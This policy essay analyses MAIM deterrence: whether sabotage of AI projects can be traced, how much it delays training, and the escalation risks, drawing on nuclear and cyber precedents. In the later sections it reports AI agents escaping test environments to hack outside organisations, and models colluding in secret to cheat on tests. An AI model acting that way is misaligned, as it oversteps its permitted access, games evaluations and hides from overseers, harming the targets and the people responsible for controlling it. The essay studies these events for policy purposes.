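On 10 November, Bessent described a wider agenda, saying that Trump had directed the dialogue on superintelligence and that it would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, with another round of talks due that month, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert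 Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

An incident channel could prevent some false alarms, because a government that noticed something strange could ask about it before sending saboteurs. It would also reveal few secrets, so it is a plausible first step towards the gradual verification that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. But each side would decide what to report, and a government that had secretly crossed a red line would have no reason to disclose it. The next step would probably be to count chips, which would be hard to negotiate while the two governments keep their dispute over chip exports out of the talks.

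## Does it matter whether an attack can be traced?

If a large training run failed a month before it was due to finish, the government behind it might question its rivals through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up, and each rival would deny involvement. To strategists, attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, to a standard that others will accept. In the debate about MAIM, it also means telling sabotage from an ordinary fault, and finding out which state, if any, is behind a hidden project or an attack by an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps on its own). Unlike a state hit by a missile, which would know that it had been attacked and almost certainly by whom, a state whose training run failed might know neither.

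### Deterrence by an unknown attacker

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the difficulty of tracing attacks counts against MAIM. They ask whom a state should punish after an attack by "an autonomous swarm with no clear operator". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who carries it out.

As an account of why a state might decide against starting a project, the reply is convincing. If three rivals each have an independent 30% chance of wrecking the project, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

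1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

A state can weigh the risk that its AI project will be sabotaged without knowing which rival would do it. Anonymity may even make the threat of sabotage more credible. Suppose that wrecking a rival's project would benefit the saboteur by 40 units and retaliation would harm it by 100. If the victim always traces the attack, the saboteur loses 60 on balance and will probably leave the project alone. If the victim has only a 30% chance of tracing it, the expected harm from retaliation is 30, and sabotage becomes worthwhile.

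In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, asks how a state could protect its AI projects. One of his options is to threaten retaliation, but that threat will hardly deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. He adds that no state could bomb American data centres anonymously, and that an attack subtle enough to deny may also do less damage. Under mutual deterrence, every state threatens other states' projects while trying to protect its own. Deniability helps with the first task and hinders the second, so Mueller's argument is compatible with the one Hendrycks and Khoja make.

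But Hendrycks and Khoja also want limited sabotage to serve as a warning. That fails if the victim mistakes the sabotage for a fault, repairs the damage and continues its project, or if it blames the wrong state and directs its complaints or retaliation there. The saboteur could privately admit responsibility, which would deliver the warning and avoid a public quarrel. However, it would lose the protection of anonymity, and to be believed it would have to reveal details that only the attacker could know.

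Assurance depends on attribution too. A state might halt its most dangerous project after a rival promises to leave its other data centres alone, only for one of them to fail a month later. Unless the state can rule out sabotage by the rival, it may conclude that halting the project made it no safer. Attribution is also needed to punish a reckless saboteur, such as one whose attack on a data centre also cuts the power to a hospital.

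### Blaming the wrong rival

An untraced attack could start a fight between two states that did not want one. Suppose State A leads in AI. State B is close behind and has publicly threatened to sabotage any intelligence recursion. State C is far behind and has said nothing. C secretly wrecks A's largest training run, using tools that resemble B's.

Before looking at the evidence, A's analysts think there is a 50% chance that B was responsible, a 20% chance that C was, and a 30% chance of an ordinary fault. They then find traces of B's usual tools. They would expect to find such traces 80% of the time if B was responsible, 40% of the time if C was, and 5% of the time after a fault, through misreading the data. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives

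B: 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40
C: 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08
Fault: 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015

These add up to 0.495, and B accounts for about 81% of the total. A therefore retaliates against B. To B, this looks like an unprovoked attack by the leading state, perhaps to clear the way for a bid for dominance. C has delayed A's project and set its rivals, A and B, against each other.

B's own policy contributed to the mistake, because a state that announces it will sabotage dangerous projects becomes the obvious suspect whenever such a project fails. MAIM calls for states to make these threats openly, so a state that follows it has more to lose from poor attribution than one that keeps quiet.

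Wildeford and Delaney's worry about imitation fits into the same calculation. If AI let C copy B's methods perfectly, A would be as likely to find those traces after an attack by C as after one by B. The probability that B was responsible would fall to 70%, and the probability that C was responsible would rise to 28%. A would be less likely to strike B in error, but only if its analysts knew how well C could now imitate B. Analysts using the old figures would still be 81% sure that B was responsible.

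### How well governments trace cyberattacks

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels. Technical staff work out how the intrusion happened, analysts work out what the attacker was trying to do, and political leaders decide who was responsible and what to do about it. This account rejects the once-common view of attribution as a technical puzzle that investigators could either solve or not. Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that the outcome depends on skill, time and how much is at stake.

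Jon Lindsay reached a related conclusion in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) by considering the incentives of attackers and victims. Attacks on valuable, well-protected targets take complex operations, which leave more clues, and the victims investigate harder. Anonymity therefore protects minor attacks much better than serious ones. A leading AI project is among the most valuable targets, so Lindsay's argument suggests that its owner would usually identify a saboteur in the end. Past cases give this some support. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* calls attribution tedious but notes that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have attributed much of the significant activity.

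The table shows how long the US government took to make a formal public accusation in five major cases.

| Attack | Became known | Formal US accusation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures hack | 24 November 2014 | North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 days |
| WannaCry ransomware | 12 May 2017 | North Korea, 18 December 2017 | About seven months |
| NotPetya malware | 27 June 2017 | Russia, 15 February 2018 | Nearly eight months |
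| SolarWinds espionage | 13 December 2020 | Russia, 15 April 2021 | Four months |
| Viasat satellite network | 24 February 2022 | Russia, 10 May 2022 | Two and a half months |

These figures probably overstate how long the investigations took, because a government may know who was responsible well before it chooses to say so. For example, American agencies said in early January 2021 that the SolarWinds attackers were likely Russian. Even so, a state that had just lost its main AI project and feared falling behind might not wait four months before hitting back at somebody.

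Investigators also find machines more easily than they find the people responsible. *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* reports that the most advanced states no longer have much trouble identifying the computers behind an intrusion, but that legal responsibility is still hard to establish. States can widen this gap by having non-state groups carry out the attacks, a practice that *Honing Cyber Attribution* examines. Even a government that is sure who was responsible may fail to persuade others. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution*, doubts persist because official accusations often rest on intelligence that states will not share. A victim could still send the culprit a private warning, but would find it much harder to get allies to join sanctions.

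### What AI has changed

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was behind the campaign, but it published little evidence that outsiders could check.

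The attackers had used a commercial service, so its provider could examine their accounts and their instructions to the model, evidence that earlier hackers rarely left behind. An attacker that runs a downloadable model on its own computers leaves no such record with a provider.

AI also makes an attack's sophistication a less useful clue to who launched it. Investigators have often taken sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an attack, because few others had the skill. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, says that sophisticated attacks no longer require a nation state's resources. If he is right, the complexity that Lindsay argues makes anonymity harder will reveal less about who the attacker was, though it may still leave plenty of traces.

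Defenders benefit from AI as well. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face learned what the agent had done, but still did not know which model had powered it or who was running it.

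### Sabotage that looks like a fault

All of this assumes that the victim knows it has been attacked. Sabotage of a training run is easy to mistake for an ordinary fault, because large clusters fail often. The best-documented case is Meta's Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. In six cases the suspected cause was silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error.

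Meta's run averaged about 54 interruptions a week. If they occurred at random, the weekly number would typically vary by about seven (the square root of 54), so five extra interruptions in a week would not stand out. They would also hardly delay the run. Meta kept it going more than 90% of the time, so all the interruptions together delayed it by less than five and a half days, and a tenth more interruptions would have added about half a day.

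That supports Mueller's suggestion that deniable attacks may do less damage, at least when they only interrupt training. An attack that let the run finish but left the model weaker would be more worrying, because the developers might blame the result on their own methods. The Stuxnet worm, identified in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges in ways that could pass for mechanical trouble. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted responsibility.

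Sabotage that the victim never recognises can hold a project back, but it doesn't deter anyone from starting the next one. Mistaking an ordinary fault for sabotage may be more dangerous. Once states expect sabotage, they have to consider every breakdown a possible attack. If Meta's engineers had mistaken one interruption in 400 for a hostile act, they would have raised about one false alarm during that run. A government could reduce this risk by requiring developers to keep good records of ordinary faults, so that investigators can compare suspicious ones against them.

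The political scientist James Fearon, writing about military computer systems in the same collection as Mueller, argues that commanders who cannot tell an enemy's interference from their own mistakes will have less confidence in any complex operation. If both sides have these doubts, they may be slower to start a war. A government might likewise hesitate to rely on a single giant AI project for its security. But commanders have these doubts before an operation begins, when holding back is easy. After a project has failed, the same uncertainty can make a government more suspicious of a rival.

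### Finding out whose project it is

A state that discovers a secret data centre may not know who is using it. The user could be a foreign company that rents the computing power, and that company's government may sincerely deny knowing about the project.

A saboteur needs to know only where a data centre is, but a deterrer that wants to threaten the owner must know who the owner is and decide whether to hold the host country responsible too. If it attacks a data centre in a third country, it creates a dispute with a government that may have thought it was renting out ordinary office computing.

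Sometimes even the developer does not know what its systems are doing. According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), a group of OpenAI models began colluding in the spring to cheat on cybersecurity tests and swapped notes on a secret message board, and OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks.

### Attacks that no government ordered

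The agent that broke into Hugging Face turned out to belong to OpenAI. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards removed, when the models found a way out of the test environment and onto the internet. OpenAI (2026) says all the evidence suggests that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reconstructs the timeline from press reports and Hugging Face's account. The agent left its test environment around 9 July 2026 and was inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. On the weekend of 18 July, OpenAI's staff found evidence in their logs linking the agent to the intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI, and made its role public on 21 July.

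Attribution took less than two weeks, faster than in any of the five earlier cases, because the company responsible came forward. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the incident shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests,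 OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed further cases on a single day in August. One agent had used fake identities to plant malicious code, and another had broken into a real website.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) concludes that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the agent had been a Chinese company's model. That possibility is realistic. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the limits of a test environment developed by the British institute. An American security firm announced the finding. A state that traced an attack to a Chinese model would therefore still have to find out who was running it.

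*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water and power systems. Players who suspected China treated the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. But if an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to forestall China and get its help at the same time. In the next stage, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

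An attack that no government ordered is weak evidence of hostile intent but good evidence about the developer's capabilities and controls. The Hugging Face incident showed that OpenAI had an unreleased model more capable than those it was selling and could not reliably contain it. A government could therefore accept that an attack was an accident and still feel more threatened by the project behind it.

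Victims can look at what the agent did for signs that the attack was an accident. According to the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier reproduces, the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. A spy agency would probably have taken more. But to learn this, investigators had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, partly from logs recovered from another machine the agent had used. A government could also disguise a deliberate attack as a runaway test, so a rule that excused every apparent accident would invite abuse. A more robust rule would require a state to stop the agent, share its logs and repair the damage whatever the cause, and would allow retaliation only when there is evidence that the attack was ordered.

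Some responses do not depend on attribution. The players in RAND's exercises favoured strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, whoever was to blame. These measures would allow time for an investigation and for the state behind the agent to discover its own involvement, which can take months. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but the company did not find it until 24 July. If a foreign government had asked about that intrusion in May, American officials could have denied it in good faith.

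## Could sabotage stop a project, or only delay it?

An attacker that escapes blame still has to do enough damage to matter. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable a dangerous project before it nears completion, while Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, expects developers to repair the damage and carry on.

The length of the delay depends mainly on how much of the project an attack reaches and how soon the owner can replace what it lost. Suppose a project has W months of work left and permanently loses a share x of its chips. If the work slows in proportion, the rest of it takes

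W / (1 − x)

months. With ten months left, losing 11% of the chips adds a little over a month, losing half adds ten months, and losing 90% adds seven and a half years. If replacements arrive after R months, the delay is at most x × R, so losing half the chips for a year costs no more than six months.

An attacker can also strike repeatedly. If each attack comes before the target has recovered from the last, the attacker can keep the project stopped for as long as the attacks continue. Otherwise, the project continues at a lower speed. For example, a project that loses ten days in every thirty finishes a year's work in eighteen months.

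Even a short delay can matter in a close race. A three-month interruption would wipe out a three-month lead, and during a recursion, when AI speeds up AI research, it would hold back far more progress than usual. Sabotage could therefore keep one state from pulling ahead without stopping its project. But if both sides sabotage each other about equally, the leader keeps its lead and both projects are delayed.

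### What each step on the ladder could reach

The table lists the steps of the MAIM escalation ladder. Its recovery times are rough judgements, because no government has openly attacked a frontier AI project.

| Step | What it could reach | Likely recovery time | The target's main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Nothing directly, but it shows the attacker what to target | None needed | Better company security |
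| Covert sabotage | Usually one training run or system at a time | Days to months, depending on how soon the developer notices | Saved copies and close monitoring |
| Open cyberattack | One site, or several that share the same equipment | Days if only software fails, months if hardware breaks | Separate systems and spare parts |
| Physical strikes | Any site the attacker can find and hit | Many months to years for each site | Spare sites, air defences, burial |
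| Wider hostilities | The economy, including the supply of chips | Months to years | Stockpiles and domestic chip plants |

Saved copies of a model are the best protection against covert sabotage. Developers regularly save these snapshots during training, so after a sudden failure they only have to make repairs and redo the work since the last snapshot. They lose more work if the damage is hidden. If something begins to corrupt a 90-day run on day 30 and the developer notices on day 50, the developer has to go back to day 30 and loses 20 days. If the developer has kept only the past week's snapshots, all of them contain the damage and all 50 days are lost.

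Abecassis expects developers to notice interference because they track a model's performance closely during training. Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that training results vary unpredictably even when nothing is wrong, so sabotage can be mistaken for normal variation. Both points can be right, because close tracking should reveal a large loss of performance but may miss a small one.

Abecassis also doubts that open cyberattacks can reach a whole project, because data centres have different equipment and operators, and staff who see an attack spreading can turn off the power. This variety protects a country's AI industry better than it protects a single project, which may depend on a few sites filled with nearly identical chips.

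The same concentration makes physical strikes more effective, because frontier data centres are hard to put underground, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out. Destroying a country's entire computing power would be much harder. Even destroying every site in Epoch AI's database would leave roughly half of the world's AI computing power.

An attack on chips can slow a project at any stage, but it cannot easily destroy a finished model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a single drive. The owner can keep copies in several places and run them on whatever chips survive. The developer already has such a model when a recursion starts, so an attack at that red line could remove the computing power needed to run thousands of AI researchers, but it probably could not destroy the models themselves.

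Replacing the chips could be the slow part. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. But chips already installed would keep running, and better algorithms would get more out of them. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a sixth each year, a project that had lost half its chips would make up for the loss in less than five months. It would take longer in practice, because researchers also need chips to find better algorithms.

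### Three attacks on nuclear programmes

The record of attacks on nuclear programmes gives some idea of what sabotage can achieve.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel later said the attack had set Iraq back by at least ten years. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, partly because France eventually withdrew from plans to replace it. A state that depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips could also struggle to rebuild after sabotage if those suppliers withdrew.

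But the attack may have made Iraq more determined. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, although it also pushed the country onto a slower technical path. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the programme grew from 400 staff to 7,000 and from $400 million to $10 billion. Hamza's later claims about Iraqi weapons proved unreliable, so these figures may be wrong too. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

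Abecassis writes that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. This matches the original December 2010 analysis by David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, which estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. Albright's team inferred the losses from international inspectors' counts, and centrifuges of this type often broke down without sabotage. The percentage also depends on whether the total includes all installed machines or only those enriching uranium, which were fewer than half at the time.

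The length of the delay is also disputed. In 2012 David Sanger of The New York Times reported internal American estimates of 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while the worm was supposedly destroying centrifuges. Barzashka thought the attack might even have helped Iran by making it protect its facilities more carefully.

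The attacks of June 2025 used far more force. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and on 22 June American aircraft struck the plants at Fordow and Natanz while missiles hit a site at Isfahan. A preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which the press obtained within days, put the delay at a few months. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July a Pentagon spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years, probably closer to two. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could resume enriching some uranium within months.

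These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A country can restart a few centrifuges long before it rebuilds its enrichment industry. After an attack on an AI project, governments could likewise disagree over whether to count the time until training resumes or until the project regains its former scale.

Before the attacks, Iran also had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade, and inspectors could not confirm afterwards where it was. Like a saved copy of a model, such a stockpile holds much of the value of earlier work and is far easier to move than the plant that produced it.

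Evidence on Iran's resolve is mixed. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, and satellite images later showed construction continuing at a deeply buried site near Natanz. Yet in November its foreign minister said the attacks on its facilities had stopped all enrichment. Nobody can say how hard Iraq or Iran would have pushed their nuclear programmes if they had not been attacked. But Osirak suggests that an attack on a company's data centre might lead its government to take over the work, spend more on it and hide it better.

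### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, drones directly struck two commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. A strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The attacks therefore show that drones can damage data centres, but they were not attempts to stop an AI project.

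Amazon's first estimates of the recovery time were far too optimistic. On 2 March it expected that restoring power and connectivity to the affected part of its Bahrain operation would take at least a day, according to the status updates collected in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). By the end of April neither the UAE nor the Bahrain region could support customers' applications, and the company expected several more months of disruption, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

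On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore data and services held only in one of its three UAE zones. Each zone is a group of data centres kept separate so that a failure in one zone does not bring down the others. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update in the coming months.

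InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones, despite the separation between them, and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to survive. On 2 March Amazon had mentioned only one affected zone there, so further damage may explain part of the change in its estimates.

Customers recovered much faster than the buildings did. By September most had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Some storage functions in the UAE were already improving on 3 March, according to status updates collected by IsDown (2026).

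An AI project could use the same defence only if another site had room for its work. A bank can move its website to a small part of another data centre, but a frontier training run may need more chips than any spare site has. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that computing capacity was already scarce. A government could take chips from other users in an emergency, but it would still need to connect enough of them to resume the run. The Gulf strikes suggest that physical attacks can close a site for more than half a year, but that the work done there may stop for only days if copies and spare capacity exist elsewhere.

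### What happens in tabletop exercises

Wargames let people explore attacks that nobody has tried. Abecassis draws on two tabletop exercises, AI 2027 and one he calls Superintelligence Rising, which is probably Intelligence Rising. American and Chinese players often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly, and the result was fairly stable. As of April 2025, he had not seen espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halt AI development in any game, although he acknowledged that the sample was small.

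Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019. Players act as government leaders and company executives while AI becomes more powerful. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action to keep the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. Disruptions to the chip supply in these games have slowed AI progress without stopping it, and have made the situation less stable.

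These results are better evidence of how people behave than of how well sabotage works. The game's designers or referee decide how much an attack slows a project, so a game in which sabotage causes only delays may just reflect their expectations. A different referee could decide that a strike ends the race. In at least one other wargame, players used non-nuclear missiles to destroy data centres, removing much of the world's computing power.

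RAND has run more sessions, but with other aims. Girven reports that over about a year its Infinite Potential team held 52 two-hour exercises, each using one of nine crisis scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 people per session. They are meant to identify the decisions and capabilities a government would need in a crisis, and Girven says that prediction is not the goal. Two hours is also too short for players to experience much of a recovery that might take months.

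### Could a state protect its projects in time?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hardening data centres is too slow and expensive. They estimate that building a large one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would be difficult to cool and hard to expand later. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and being underground would not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff.

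The argument about time is stronger than the argument about cost. Haranas reports that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, so a government that thinks its survival is at stake could afford several hundred billion dollars. The first building at Horinger took 20 months. If an underground version took three to five times as long, it would take between five and more than eight years. A state that started digging in December 2026 would finish after the date when some observers expect a recursion to become possible.

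Burying a data centre would still make it much harder to attack. In June 2025 the United States dropped twelve of its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, and few other countries have comparable weapons. The Gulf strikes have increased interest in building underground. In September the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A rival could find such a project threatening even if it were purely civilian.

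Air defences are quicker to deploy than tunnels but already in short supply. The war with Iran heavily depleted American munitions, including high-end missile interceptors, according to *Featured Reports*, a page of summaries from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Interceptors used to protect data centres would be unavailable for cities and air bases. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no current system can defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles.

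A state could also avoid depending on any single site. Suppose it spreads a project evenly over ten sites and an attacker destroys two. The project loses a fifth of its computing power, so work that would have taken ten months takes twelve and a half. If all the chips had been in one building, a single successful strike would have stopped the work until the state could replace them. But dispersal slows the training of a single model, even if nobody attacks.

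In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and hope that resilience would deter conflict over AI and keep attacks from disrupting American progress. Under MAIM, by contrast, stability depends on projects being vulnerable to attack, so any gain in resilience would weaken the threat.

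The easiest form of protection is better security at the companies. Fixing the laboratories' lax security would take time and effort in a competitive race, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but a company can restrict access to its systems and keep protected copies of its models much sooner than it can build a data centre under a mountain. Lax security, which makes covert sabotage look easy today, is therefore one of the first weaknesses a determined state would try to fix.

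### How AI changes cyberattack and defence

AI agents became much better at hacking in 2026. According to CNAS, Google DeepMind and Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic that summer in disclosing that their agents had escaped containment during cyber tests. These escapes were accidental, but a government could use similar abilities against a rival's project deliberately and with far more preparation.

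The most obvious benefit of AI for an attacker is that it can try more often. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If better defences cut the chance per attempt to 1%, the chance over twenty attempts falls to 18%. But if AI lets the attacker make 100 attempts for the same effort, the chance returns to 63%. AI could also help attackers adapt to different kinds of equipment, which would weaken Abecassis's argument that variety limits the damage. After getting in, however, the attacker still has to do damage that the target cannot quickly repair.

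Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, and to investigate faster, as Hugging Face did in July. AI could also monitor training runs for subtle changes in performance that people would miss, reducing the work lost to hidden damage. These benefits will arrive unevenly, because a well-funded laboratory may repair its software in days, while a power company or a supplier of cooling equipment may run old systems for years.

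An advantage in AI probably helps a project's owner most when the project is close to the red line. A laboratory on the verge of a recursion has the best model in the world and can use it for defence before releasing it, while a state a year behind has to attack with weaker tools. If AI improves defence faster than attack, the lower steps of the escalation ladder could stop working one after another, until only physical strikes could do serious damage. Hendrycks and colleagues considered such strikes "likely unnecessary" in 2025, but that judgement depends on cyberattacks remaining effective.

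The events of 2026 do not show that defence has reached this point, since some organisations did not notice that escaped agents had broken into their systems. For now, attackers seem to have the advantage, especially against the ordinary companies that AI projects depend on. A deterrer that expects to lose this advantage has a reason to attack early, before its rival's models can keep it out.

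## Would a state carry out the threat, and could the fight be kept small?

A state that can sabotage its rival's project may still decide against it, because the rival could hit back, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. If the rival doubts that the state would carry out its threat, it has little reason to stop, however good the state's hackers and missiles are. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller explains why such doubts matter less for nuclear threats. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation worries a government, because the loss would be so great. A more limited punishment has to be more likely to have the same effect.

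### When an attack is worth the risk

After an alarm, the deterrer has to compare what an attack might prevent with what it might start. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, s the probability that sabotage works, H the harm that successful sabotage would avert, and C the expected cost of escalation. An attack is worthwhile only if

p × s × H > C.

Suppose H is 100 and sabotage has a 50% chance of working. If 32% of alarms are true, as with the weaker monitoring in the earlier example, the deterrer should attack only if it expects the harm from escalation to be less than 16. If 83% are true, the limit rises to about 41.

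An expected harm of 16 can come from a likely quarrel or an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose the deterrer considers nuclear war ten times as bad as the harm it wants to avert, and ignores any other harm from attacking. It should then attack on the weaker alarm only if the chance of nuclear war is below 1.6%, and on the stronger one only if it is below about 4.1%. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so two advisers who agree on every fact about the rival's project could still disagree about whether to attack it.

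H also depends on what the deterrer can do with the time it gains. A six-month delay averts little harm if the rival then finishes its project before the deterrer has caught up or negotiated a settlement.

The threatened state has to guess how the deterrer will make this calculation. It knows what its own project is doing, but not how much the deterrer can see. If it thinks it has hidden the work well, it will expect the deterrer to be unsure whether a red line has been crossed, and so to hesitate. Poor observation therefore weakens the threat even before anyone crosses a red line.

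### When leaders might choose a preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, examine what would push leaders towards such an attack. RAND later retitled the study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four variables in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*):

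- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive measures would work
- how much those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands it might make once it is stronger.

The first and last items largely determine H in the sum above, the second determines s, and the third determines C. The list does not include false alarms separately, although leaders would have to base their expectations on some estimate of the rival's progress.

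Under this framework, the pressure to attack a rival's AI project depends heavily on how quickly AI brings change. If advanced AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to use force. The pressure is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and the first mover to keep its lead. Even then, they would have to believe that force could stop the rival without starting a general war.

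After analysing three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI has seen what the technology can do and may have better weapons, while a state without it would be attacking a stronger opponent over a danger it has not seen first-hand. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on trailing states to restrain the leader.

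Clark warns that, given these findings, telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to start a war over it. MAIM has a similar problem. Its threat is believable only if governments take superintelligence seriously, but the more they fear it, the less evidence they would need before attacking. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, but admits that the US government has little control over this because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors.

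Some of the fear may be misplaced. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming first strike against well-positioned nuclear forces. Even a near-perfect missile defence would not make a state safe, because an enemy could smuggle bombs in or deliver them with underwater drones. If so, the leader in AI could not simply dictate terms to a nuclear power, and sabotage would avert less harm than MAIM assumes. If AGI does threaten nuclear deterrence, countries will take high-risk steps to preserve it, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The threat of sabotage would then be most credible, but both sides would also be most anxious about their nuclear weapons.

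### China's bomb and the missiles in Cuba

American leaders considered a preventive attack in the early 1960s, as China approached its first nuclear test. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be a grave danger, and in July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and covert sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

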